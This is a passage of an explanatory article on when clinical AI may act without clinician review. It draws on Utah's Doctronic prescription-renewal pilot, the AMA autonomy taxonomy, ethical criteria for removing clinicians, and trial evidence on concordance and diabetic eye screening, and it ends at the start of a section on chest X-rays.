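# Governing clinical AI that acts with little human intervention: permissibility, accountability and patient protection

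## What does it mean for clinical AI to act with little human intervention?

Clinical AI is software used in patient care to read scans, sort patients by urgency, suggest diagnoses and, more recently, renew prescriptions. Most of it advises a clinician, who then decides, but the output of some systems takes effect before any clinician has looked at the case. Doctors, regulators and companies disagree about when that is acceptable, partly because they use the word "autonomous" for quite different arrangements.

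A woman in Utah who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left can ask a chatbot on Doctronic's website to renew her prescription. The company operates under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state conditionally promises not to enforce certain licensing rules during a pilot. The software confirms that she is in Utah and typically checks a government ID and a selfie against existing records, according to Medical Economics (2026). It then finds lisinopril on the formulary, the list of roughly 190 medicines it may renew.

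The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out what happens next. She photographs her pill bottle, and the software reads the label and matches the name to her identity. It then queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it has to escalate, meaning it hands her case to a clinician instead of deciding it. Otherwise the chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and what has changed in her health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalate, but it cannot change the dose or start a new drug. The renewal reaches her pharmacy with a label showing that an AI system produced it, and the pharmacist may refer it to a Doctronic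 physician. Doctronic's *Prescription refills* page lists the fee as $4.

The software decides with fairly little information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a dispensing record does not reliably include blood pressure readings from a clinic or recent kidney tests, which matter for some blood-pressure drugs. The software has to rely on the patient's answers for whatever is missing.

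For the first 250 patients, a physician must also review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, a step the patient never sees. Seven months after launch the pilot was still in that phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October 2026 a Hungarian news article, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, still described a physician approving every recommendation. Without that review, the woman's experience would be the same, but a physician would no longer be making the decision.

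### Two definitions and five places to stand

Autonomous clinical AI is software whose output leads to a clinical action without a clinician having to approve that case first. Low-intervention clinical AI is software whose decisions clinicians review only in part, only afterwards, or only when the system flags a case. The terms overlap a lot, but autonomy describes a single decision, while low intervention describes how much clinical attention a whole service gets. If physicians approve the riskiest tenth of cases and software decides the rest, the service is low-intervention and is autonomous in nine cases out of ten. Doctronic's chatbot is neither autonomous nor low-intervention as long as a physician approves every prescription renewal.

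*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026), a paper on diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, uses nearly the same definition. Its autonomous diagnostic agent analyses a patient's own data without real-time input from a clinician, produces an output that someone is meant to act on, and requires no human review before that action. The last condition does the most to separate these agents from advisory software, much of which meets the other two.

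Requiring a clinician to approve each case beforehand is the only form of oversight that lets them stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. It also takes the most clinical time, because the clinician must review every case.

Reviewing every case afterwards takes nearly as much time as reviewing it beforehand and protects patients less. The reviewer can telephone the patient, cancel a remaining supply or have the developer (the organisation that builds the product) correct the software, but the patient may already have taken the drug. How long a review can safely wait depends on the drug. In another Utah pilot, where an app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, physicians review one stage of prescriptions weekly, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A week's delay is tolerable for a cream that reddens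 the skin but might not be for a blood thinner.

Reviewing a sample of decisions takes less work than reviewing them all. It estimates how often the system errs but leaves most individual errors uncorrected. Suppose software issues 1,000 prescription renewals in a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample contains one of the ten on average, and about one time in three it contains none.

A clinician who only answers escalations sees only the cases that a person or the software has flagged. This works when the software detects that it is having difficulty, but a confident mistake goes uncaught unless the patient or the pharmacist notices it. Developers therefore add hard stops, which are fixed rules that forbid the system to proceed regardless of its own assessment. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the chatbot of Legion, a company with its own renewal pilot in Utah, must hand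 over any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania, is pregnant, or asks for a human.

Finally, an AI system may advise people without a clinician taking part. Brown and Yamoah give the example of symptom-checking chatbots on mobile phones in Ghana, which tell people whether to seek care.

Real services combine these positions and change them over time. In Utah's pilots, clinicians first approve every decision, then review all decisions after the fact, and later review only a sample, with escalation available throughout. A clinician's name on the paperwork is poor evidence of what part they played. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no person writes them, and Doctronic's contract protects clinicians from certain licensing penalties when their only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

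### Autonomy in one step of care

Software may control one step of a patient's care while a clinician controls the next. A program might read a scan without a clinician, for example, and a surgeon would then decide whether to operate. In the Utah case, a clinician made the original diagnosis and chose lisinopril, and the software can only continue that treatment.

This division protects some patients much better than others. Software such as CAD4TB reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. Drawing on a deployment guide and earlier studies, Brown and Yamoah say it can work where no trained reader is present. A patient whose X-ray the software flags as suspicious goes on to further testing, which may reveal a false alarm. But a patient whose X-ray it wrongly clears may go home without reaching the next step, which the clinician controls.

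Two figures measure these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If software with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis, it flags 18 of the 20 and misses two. It also flags 196 of the 980 people without it. Lowering the threshold for an alarm would catch more of the sick but also cause more false alarms, so a developer can usually raise either figure by lowering the other.

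Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If software reports 95% confidence in each of 100 renewals, about 95 should be correct. If only 80 are, a rule that escalates everything below 90% confidence will miss all 20 errors, so the reliability of escalation depends on calibration.

Putting a person back into the process introduces automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a physician might catch nine of ten unsafe prescription renewals unaided but only six when the screen recommends approval.

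Clinical AI can also be judged against the legal standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician. Both sides of the dispute over Doctronic have invoked it. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Utah's Medical Licensing Board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard, while the state's AI office found the platform to be "operating safely at the standard of care". Physicians were overseeing the renewals at the time, so that finding applies to the software and its reviewers together and does not establish how the software would perform alone.

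### A scale built for billing

The best-known American scale comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of physicians that maintains the codes US clinicians use to report their services. Its 2022 taxonomy has three classes, which the AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* explains in plain language. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data but draws no conclusions. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data, but a clinician still has to interpret the result. The codes for AI measurement of electrocardiograms belong to this class. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions independently.

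The autonomous class has three levels of its own. In the wording of the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* before its latest revision, they run as follows:

| Level | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Draws conclusions and offers options for diagnosis or treatment | Must act before anything happens, and can contest the conclusion |
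| II | Draws conclusions and initiates diagnosis or treatment options, with an alert or a chance to override | Can override, and may have to act to implement them |
| III | Draws conclusions and initiates treatment | Must take the initiative to contest it |

The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel revised the taxonomy in May 2026, according to LW Consulting. The revision made the definitions more precise and kept the core structure, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

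Level I of the scale does not match the definition above. A chatbot that recommends renewals for a physician to approve seems to fit Level I, and so counts as "autonomous" although nothing happens without the physician. This is because the classes are based on the work that the software performs on the clinician's behalf, as the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* puts it. That is a sensible basis for billing, but it leaves out whether the physician spends five minutes or two seconds on the case, what share of cases anyone checks afterwards, and how much harm a wrong answer would do, so renewals of an acne cream and a blood thinner could be at the same level.

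### Advertised and actual autonomy

Vendors can mislead without saying anything false if the same word describes both a system that does the work and a system that has the final say. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) examined how wide the gap is between what vendors' claims suggest and what their systems do. Between August and December 2025, they interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

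Nearly all the interviewees said that the systems they knew ran under continuous human oversight, whatever the marketing suggested. One doctoral researcher in clinical AI put current systems at "0% autonomous". A professor of biomedical engineering described software that helps program deep brain stimulators and cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five; the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The interviewees also disagreed about the meaning of "agentic", the industry's favoured term. Technical developers meant software that plans, breaks a task into parts and uses tools, though a product can do all of this without any authority to act. Clinicians and the people who install such systems in hospitals tended to mean a workflow with fixed steps.

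The study is useful evidence of how people in the field talk and what they have seen, but much weaker evidence of which systems are in use. The participants came mostly from academic medical centres, technology companies and research institutions, and many had technical backgrounds. Few were patients, hospital administrators, regulators or frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not watch the systems at work. The paper's unqualified finding that fully autonomous systems "do not exist in clinical healthcare settings" is therefore stronger than 20 American interviews can support, and the Tanzanian X-ray software is a counterexample if it runs as Brown and Yamoah describe. The interviews also ended just before Doctronic's launch in January 2026.

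Still, Doctronic fits the pattern. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* described the pilot as a test of "autonomous AI", and Doctronic's website tells patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". Yet about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that a licensed practitioner was authorising every request. The company's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors remained in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work", which is probably the fairest short description of the arrangement. That description may not stay accurate, because AP reported in July 2026 that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

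### Autonomy by default

A system can also have more autonomy than advertised. Brown and Yamoah observe that human review may be missing "by design or by default". It is missing by design when a person or organisation has decided that the software will act alone, as with X-ray software meant for places without a trained reader. Whoever made that decision can at least be asked for the evidence behind it. Autonomy arises by default when the rules require a review that does not really happen, because the queue is long, there are few staff or the software has been right recently.

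Human review is already limited in some conventional primary care, where a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests "with limited individualized review" of recent tests or changes in health, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office was arguing that critics should not hold Doctronic to a standard that existing practice fails to meet, which is fair as a comparison with the care a patient would otherwise get. But if physicians only glance at refill requests prepared by people, there is little reason to expect them to read more closely when software has prepared the request and attached a recommendation.

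The definitions also fail to cover default autonomy. A system whose output a clinician must approve is not autonomous under Brown and Yamoah's third condition, or under any rule based only on whether review is mandatory. Yet a clinician who clicks "approve" without reading the output has taken responsibility for a decision the software made. The Utah office concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, so it is hard to say how common approval without reading is, even without AI.

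## When is it permissible to take the clinician out of a decision?

Human review can lapse unnoticed, or a hospital can decide to end it. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, ask when that decision is permissible and base their answer on a single piece of software that performs a narrow task.

Lumbar spinal stenosis is a narrowing of the spaces in the lower back that nerves pass through. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, measures the narrowing at several points on an MRI scan and grades each one. Researchers in Singapore, including the paper's co-author James Hallinan, built a program called Spine AI that does the same. Muyskens and colleagues would let it work without a radiologist. A clinician would still see the patient before the scan, and a surgeon would still decide afterwards whether to operate.

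They hold that removing the radiologist is permissible if the software performs at least as well as a human expert, an error carries little risk for the patient, and automation greatly improves wellbeing. Their abstract adds a fourth criterion, that the task is not "essentially or importantly human".

### The criteria applied to a spine scan

Spine AI graded scans about as well as specialist radiologists in a trial run. It also helped less experienced readers, whose agreement score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 when they used it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That matched a specialist's score, but it was achieved by people working with the software, so it provides little evidence of how well the software performs alone. The developers recommended keeping the radiologist at the centre of the process. Muyskens and colleagues accept that the technology is not yet ready, and their argument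 concerns a later version.

Muyskens and colleagues rate the risk as low because stenosis does not threaten life and a clinician examines the patient before and after the scan. A false alarm is unlikely to lead to needless surgery, since the surgeon considers the symptoms as well as the grade. They pay much less attention to missed cases. If the software misses a severe narrowing, the patient may never reach the next clinician, as with a wrongly cleared chest X-ray.

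How much automation improves wellbeing depends heavily on where the hospital is. Spine AI cut a radiologist's reporting time from about ten minutes per scan to three. Singapore performs around 67,000 of these scans a year, so it would save some 7,800 hours and up to 780,000 Singapore dollars annually, even with a radiologist still checking every scan. Removing the radiologist would free only the remaining three minutes per scan, or about 3,350 more hours a year. In poorer countries, patients may wait months for a reading, and some backlogged scans are never read. Automation offers far more there, although Muyskens and colleagues concede that it cannot supply missing MRI machines or surgeons.

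The grading has been described as mundane and repetitive. Patients rarely meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so most would not notice if AI read it instead.

### When no clinician follows

This argument depends on the surgeon. Suppose a hospital used the same software to discharge patients automatically whenever it graded their narrowing as mild. The software would be just as accurate, but the surgeon who might have caught its mistakes would no longer be involved. Low risk therefore depends on the whole route through care, and a developer cannot establish it by testing the software alone. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) makes the general point that autonomy is a property of the system as a hospital deploys it, not a permanent property of the model.

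Taken literally, the criteria can be sufficient even if nobody checks the system's decision afterwards, provided that an uncorrected error does little harm. Nolla's acne creams are a plausible case, because a patient whose skin reddens can see the problem and stop using the cream. A wrong renewal of lisinopril is harder to defend, because a patient cannot feel a slow decline in kidney function. When no clinician checks the decision, the criteria must therefore also require that someone or something is likely to detect an error while it is still reversible. Muyskens and colleagues could leave this requirement out because a surgeon was present. The error could be detected by the patient, a pharmacist, a scheduled blood test or the system's own escalation.

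The number of patients affected also matters. If software serves two million patients and seriously harms one in 10,000, it harms 200 people. A thousand clinicians with 2,000 patients each and the same rate of serious harm would also harm 200, but their mistakes would vary. Software can repeat one mistake in every patient of a certain kind, and a faulty update can introduce that mistake everywhere overnight. A risk that looks low for each patient may therefore still justify keeping a clinician somewhere in the service.

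### Who decides that a risk is low?

Muyskens and colleagues define risk by what happens "in the event of an error", meaning its severity, but they do not say who should judge it, and opinions differ widely on where to draw the line. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (2025) proposes that human oversight be proportionate to potential harm and that regulators enforce it through medical device certification. Its examples of high-stakes uses include diagnosis, and grading a spinal scan is a step in diagnosis. It would therefore treat as high-stakes a task that the Singapore argument considers low-risk, although the two proposals sound compatible in principle.

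Members of the public also disagree. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant wanted a human always in the loop in "critical domains like healthcare" and would let AI operate independently only for lower-stakes uses. Another thought some single decisions could go ahead without human oversight.

The developer usually knows most about how a product fails, but it profits from a low rating. A hospital with a long waiting list has a similar incentive. Sullivan would require investigators to write down their thresholds before a trial begins, along with what they will do if the software crosses one, and would have independent reviewers check whether they did it. This stops people from changing the thresholds after seeing favourable results. Somebody still has to set them, and severity is partly a value judgement. Three extra months of back pain may be a nuisance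 to an office worker but may lead a warehouse worker to lose their job. Patients therefore have a claim to help set the thresholds, and neither the developer nor the hospital should set them alone.

### When the criteria conflict

Muyskens and colleagues do not rank their criteria, and one of their examples shows why a ranking would help. They report that Hong Kong has trialled automated reading of head scans for bleeding inside the skull, with no human in the loop. They suggest that higher stakes can make automation more urgent, and a fast reading is valuable here because the condition is so dangerous. But a missed bleed can kill, so this use fails the low-risk criterion.

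The faster way to make a decision can be less accurate, even when the stakes are ordinary. The following example uses invented figures for harms per 1,000 patients, including harms from wrong decisions and from waiting for a decision.

| Route (invented figures) | Harm from errors | Harm from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| AI decides | 13 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| AI decides, and its errors are twice as severe | 26 | 0.5 | 26.5 |

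In the middle row, the AI makes more harmful errors than the clinician, so it fails the performance criterion. But it causes less harm in total because almost nobody waits, so a hospital that insisted on equal accuracy would choose the option that harms more people.

In the bottom row, the AI still makes 13 errors, but each counts double, so the clinician route is now better. The AI loses its advantage once its errors are about 12% more severe than the clinician's. Even if the errors are equally severe, it loses its advantage if the clinic shortens its queue enough that delay causes fewer than 3.5 harms. Where delay causes 30 harms, the clinician route totals 40 and the AI is better even if its errors count double. The same software could therefore be justified in one district but not in another.

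Muyskens and colleagues claim that automation is permissible when their criteria hold, not that it is wrong whenever one fails, so none of this strictly refutes them. It does count against treating every criterion as a requirement. There is still a case for making accuracy a minimum requirement, because investigators can count errors fairly directly but have to estimate harm from delay by imagining what would have happened to patients who waited. The AI's lead in the example is only 1.5 harms per 1,000, and overestimating the harm from delay could produce a lead of that size.

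### Better than what?

Every judgement so far has depended on the comparator, the care a patient would otherwise get. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found experts divided about the comparator. It used a Delphi study, in which 14 people in the United States, including ophthalmologists, ethicists and patient advocates, answered successive rounds of questions and discussed the results. The panel considered software that examines young people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

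At least 80% of respondents to the second survey agreed that the software should first be compared with an ophthalmologist, but a few panellists had argued in the earlier round that it could be clinically valuable without being as good as one. Panellists also worried about "tiers of care", in which wealthier patients see a specialist and poorer patients get only the software. They acknowledged that this was less of a concern for this product, which had detected retinopathy more accurately than human clinicians.

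Requiring software to match a specialist protects patients from an inferior substitute, but many patients will never see a specialist. If software detects 85 of every 100 cases and an ophthalmologist detects 95, withholding the software from people who have no ophthalmologist does not protect them.

For places with few radiologists, Muyskens and colleagues therefore compare having a machine read the scan with having nobody read it. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for a company that sells AI care, makes a similar case for the United States in the Los Angeles Times. Zikry writes that Americans "are choosing between AI and nothing", and describes patients who run out of an essential medicine and cannot get a refill.

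For some patients, the alternative to clinical AI is no care at all. But almost any software is better than nothing, so a company allowed to use that comparison has little reason to build something better. The lack of care is also rarely unchangeable. A district may have no radiologist because the health system decided not to pay for one.

Without AI, most patients would get ordinary practice, including its queues and tired staff. The panel's final recommendation was to test AI against current clinical practice and to measure outcomes that matter to patients as well as accuracy. Sullivan goes further and would compare whole care pathways. An ophthalmologist who looks for retinopathy may also notice a swollen optic nerve, which software built for a single disease would not report. But the software may reach people who never kept an appointment with the ophthalmologist. A comparison of accuracy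 on retinopathy alone would leave out both the additional findings and the wider reach.

For these reasons, ordinary practice is the best default comparison, provided that it means the care available to the patients the software will serve. A justification for one setting therefore doesn't carry over to another where different care is available. If a developer shows that its product is better than leaving scans unread in a rural district, it hasn't shown that the product is better than the radiologists on duty at a city hospital. The justification also lapses in the rural district if the district hires a radiologist.

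### Trust

Some objections to removing the clinician would remain even if the software outperformed clinicians in every fair comparison. Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave for work at nine because he can predict her behaviour, but he does not trust her in the way a chronically ill man trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. On the philosophical accounts that Hatherley draws on, trusting someone involves believing that they care about one's interests, or that they have an obligation and would deserve blame for failing to meet it. Neither belief makes sense for software, which has no goodwill and which nobody can sensibly blame.

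Hatherley argues that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Patients will then, in Hatherley's view, depend on something they cannot trust, and their relationships with doctors will become shallower.

Muyskens and colleagues reply that the surgeon stays at the centre of the spinal case and that public attitudes to AI vary and change. However, they present Hatherley as defending trust in medicine as an institution, when Hatherley sets institutional trust aside to focus on trust between people. A better reply starts from Hatherley's concession that AI probably has a minimal effect on trust if doctors use it as one more instrument, like a stethoscope, because patients still trust the doctor who interprets the result. That description fits spine AI but not a chatbot that takes over from a family doctor.

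The objection also gives only limited support to mandatory review. If doctors ought to defer to a more accurate system, a patient whose doctor approves its output relies on the software as much as a patient with no doctor in the loop. Hatherley's argument is a reason to protect a patient's relationship with a clinician who knows them, and a stranger who signs off renewals in a queue does not provide that relationship. The loss of trust is a real harm, but a hospital has to weigh it against delay and error.

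### Human contact

Jotterand and Bosco (2020), in *Keeping the “Human in the Loop” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, would allow technology in clinical medicine only if it serves human ends, respects personal identity and promotes human interaction. They were writing about devices that detect and alter brain activity in psychiatric patients. The worry is that a device that detects despair as a pattern of neural signals may miss the patient's own reasons for it. They believe no machine will ever understand suffering as a person does.

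The requirement to promote interaction is too strict if it applies to everything in a hospital. A machine that analyses blood samples promotes no interaction, yet nobody wants it removed. Muyskens and colleagues similarly reply that a patient loses no human contact when software replaces a radiologist the patient would never have met. They also doubt that patients always value human contact above speed and efficacy.

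A more hopeful reply is that automation gives clinicians time for their patients. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, argues that AI could restore humanity to medicine by relieving doctors of clerical work and constant screen time. Whether it does depends on employers, who may let doctors keep the time or may equally fill it with more appointments.

The objection still mostly holds when the task includes a conversation. A patient who is asked about side effects during a prescription renewal may mention a bereavement or a plan to stop eating, even though renewal seems clerical. Whether a task is "importantly human" therefore depends on what patients tend to reveal during it and whether a person would have responded. The criterion is easy to satisfy for a spinal scan and much harder to satisfy for a psychiatric prescription.

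### Consent

Patients are supposed to understand an intervention before they agree to it. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, asks whether they can when even experts cannot explain in detail why a system produced its recommendation.

In its simplest form, this objection would rule out much accepted medicine, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Patients can decide sensibly if they know that software will make the decision, how often it errs, what its errors lead to and what alternatives they have. The alternatives cause the most trouble. Iong suggests that an option to decline AI would help maintain trust, and one participant in *Cautious optimism* wanted to be able to opt in or out at any time. But a right to decline is worth little if declining means a six-month wait or no care. A deployer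 that relies on consent has to keep some clinicians available for patients who refuse, which uses some of the capacity that automation was meant to free.

### Unequal errors

An average can also hide which patients the errors affect. Nichol and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model that missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Iong points out that a vigilant physician might catch a biased recommendation that an autonomous system would act on.

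In the invented example above, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group with few members in the training data. If the clinician's 15 harms are spread evenly across patients, the group suffers 1.5 of them. If six of the AI's 13 errors then fall on the group, its members suffer about six harms, four times as many as before, while harms to the other 900 patients fall from 13.5 to about 7.5. Total harm still falls, so a hospital that looked only at totals would not see that it was making most patients safer at the expense of a minority.

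Muyskens and colleagues reply that Spine AI's developers trained it on Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian patients, and they accept that it needs further testing elsewhere. Diverse training data provides some reassurance but does not replace measuring the system's errors in each group.

Clinicians, like AI, distribute harm unevenly, partly because some patients have less access to them. In the case that Nichol and colleagues gave their panel, young people from minorities and poorer households were less likely to undergo eye screening and more likely to have retinopathy. Placing the software in diabetes clinics improved screening rates among groups that had lacked access, and its accuracy did not differ between groups. In that case, removing the specialist from the first step made care fairer. Deployers can check whether it does so elsewhere, and the panel recommended that investigators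 specify in advance how large a difference between groups would require them to modify, monitor or withhold the software.

### The cost of insisting on review

There is a serious argument that the burden of proof, which has so far rested on those who would remove the clinician, should rest on those who would require one. Required review takes up clinicians' limited time. Suppose that checking 200 AI-read scans takes a doctor ten hours and catches one serious error. If the same doctor could prevent two serious harms by seeing untreated patients during those ten hours, requiring the review leads to one more serious harm overall. Where clinicians are scarce and untreated illness is deadly, some of those harms will be deaths. Regulators can easily overlook these deaths because they will not appear in any record of AI errors.

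*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026), by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argues that once AI working alone consistently outperforms doctors working alone, a doctor who corrects the AI will tend to make its decisions worse. Review would then harm patients even if doctors were plentiful. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a response published in Robert Wachter's newsletter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare mandatory review to keeping human drivers in cars with automatic safety features. They say these cars kill 70% more people than driverless Waymo cars would.

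The comparison with driving illustrates the argument but is not evidence about medicine. The four do not claim that clinicians can already be taken out of every kind of care. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Commercial interests are also involved, since Vinod Khosla is an investor and Neal Khosla runs a company that treats patients online with AI, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* notes. The AMA, which opposes them, represents the profession whose work is at stake.

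Wachter agrees that doctors sometimes get in the way when AI has the relevant facts, but objects that Emanuel and the others undervalue what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He likens them to doormen, who kept their jobs after the arrival of automatic doors because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not cause deaths. That is a fair answer if physician review really does cause deaths, but a hospital could stop the review and keep the physician's other work by letting software choose the drug and having a doctor discuss it with the patient.

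John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Probably few would, but a patient in an emergency room already has access to doctors. Zikry's examples are birth control refills and cold sore treatment for people who cannot get an appointment. Each chose a level of risk and an alternative to AI care that support their conclusion, and both could be right about the patients they describe.

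A deeper worry is that allowing software to replace clinicians where they are scarce may prolong the scarcity. A government that can point to working software has less reason to train and pay radiologists, and the lower tier of care that the Delphi panel feared could become permanent. Yet it would be hard to justify leaving a scan unread today to keep pressure on the government for a radiologist who might arrive in ten years. A time-limited permission, renewable only if the deployer shows that clinicians are still unavailable, would address much of this worry without leaving patients' scans unread.

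The argument for taking the clinician out of a decision is weakest when a check is quick, a clinician is available and the check catches errors that matter. Singapore's three-minute review of a spinal scan may well be such a case. If so, the software that Muyskens and colleagues chose would be a better candidate for automation almost anywhere outside Singapore, where it was built.

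## How well do these systems perform, and does human review catch their errors?

Singapore's three-minute check of a spinal scan is worth keeping only if it catches mistakes that matter. Trials can show how many errors AI systems make and whether clinicians catch them, but the trials vary a lot in quality. One of the best-known figures in favour of autonomy measures how often an AI system and a clinician agree.

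### Agreement, accuracy and outcomes

Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and a clinician reach the same decision. Accuracy is the share in which the AI's decision is correct, judged against stronger evidence than that clinician's opinion, such as a biopsy. Neither measures patient outcomes, such as whether someone keeps their sight.

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) measured the first of these in 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from March 2025. Each patient chatted with Doctronic's software, which wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and then saw a clinician by video. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the software's note with the clinician's. It judged the plans compatible in 496 cases (99.2%) and the leading diagnoses matching in 81%.

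The clinicians had received the software's note before the visit, which may explain some of the agreement. GPT-4 also used a loose standard for agreement. In one case, the software's note said a woman's sore throat was probably viral and recommended an antibiotic only after a positive test for strep, a bacterial infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 counted the two plans as a match. A physician who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the software's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, but could tell which notes the software had written. Nobody followed the patients up, and the authors acknowledge that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They all own shares in the company.

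Doctronic nevertheless presents the result on its website under the heading "99% Accuracy". The company also shared it with Utah's regulators, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Utah's pilot covers prescription renewals, whereas the 500 patients had new complaints such as sinusitis and influenza. The dangers in a renewal are an outdated dose, a drug interaction or a missing kidney test. Even a perfect score in urgent care would be weak evidence that software handles these dangers well.

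High concordance means the AI's accuracy must be close to the clinicians'. If the two agree in 99 of 100 cases and the clinicians are right in 85, the AI is right in 84 to 86. High concordance is therefore more reassuring when the clinicians are accurate. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis in only 57% of 150 primary care cases. Doctorina, a different product from Doctronic, matched it in 82%, and four general-purpose models matched it in 67% to 79%.

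Software can also give good recommendations when its concordance with clinicians is low. Hayat and colleagues cite an evaluation of K Health's software in 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. The software and the clinicians agreed in 56.8% of cases. Expert reviewers rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%. If Cedars-Sinai had required high concordance before trusting the software, it would have rejected the software despite its higher ratings.

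### Eye screening

Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy has one of the longest records of working without a clinician. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to report results without a clinician interpreting them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the trial behind that decision, which tested the software on 900 patients in primary care offices. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the software could grade the images of 96.1% of patients. The manufacturer has since reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

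Accuracy has since held up in some large programmes. EyeArt, a competing product, had a sensitivity of 95.7% across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that a Thai national programme tested another system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy. A more basic difficulty in everyday clinics is getting a usable image. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two products with ophthalmologists in Germany, using photographs taken without widening the pupil, and identified missing and poor-quality images as a main obstacle to screening outside trials.

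The more persuasive evidence concerns whether patients get examined at all. In ACCESS, a randomised American trial, every young person offered autonomous AI screening at a diabetes appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those the clinic referred elsewhere and told why the examination mattered. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% of the control group. This second comparison is uneven because the control patients had a referral but no abnormal result to act on.

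Combining figures from different trials gives a rough estimate of the benefit of software screening. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy. If 22 of them keep an appointment with an eye doctor who never misses a case, 22 are diagnosed. Software with the 2018 trial's sensitivity and image quality would flag about 84, and if 64% of those follow through, about 54 would see an eye doctor, more than twice as many even though the software misses some cases. But about 30 flagged patients would still go without care, and ACCESS did not establish how much sight the screening saved.

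A trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to attend a referral if they get their results sooner. AI software flagged 275 of 827 patients for referral, and the researchers randomly assigned those 275 to hear the result at once or to wait for a human to grade their images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of the first group attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of the second, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Both groups had an AI reading, so the benefit came from telling patients while they were still in the clinic.

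### Chest X-rays

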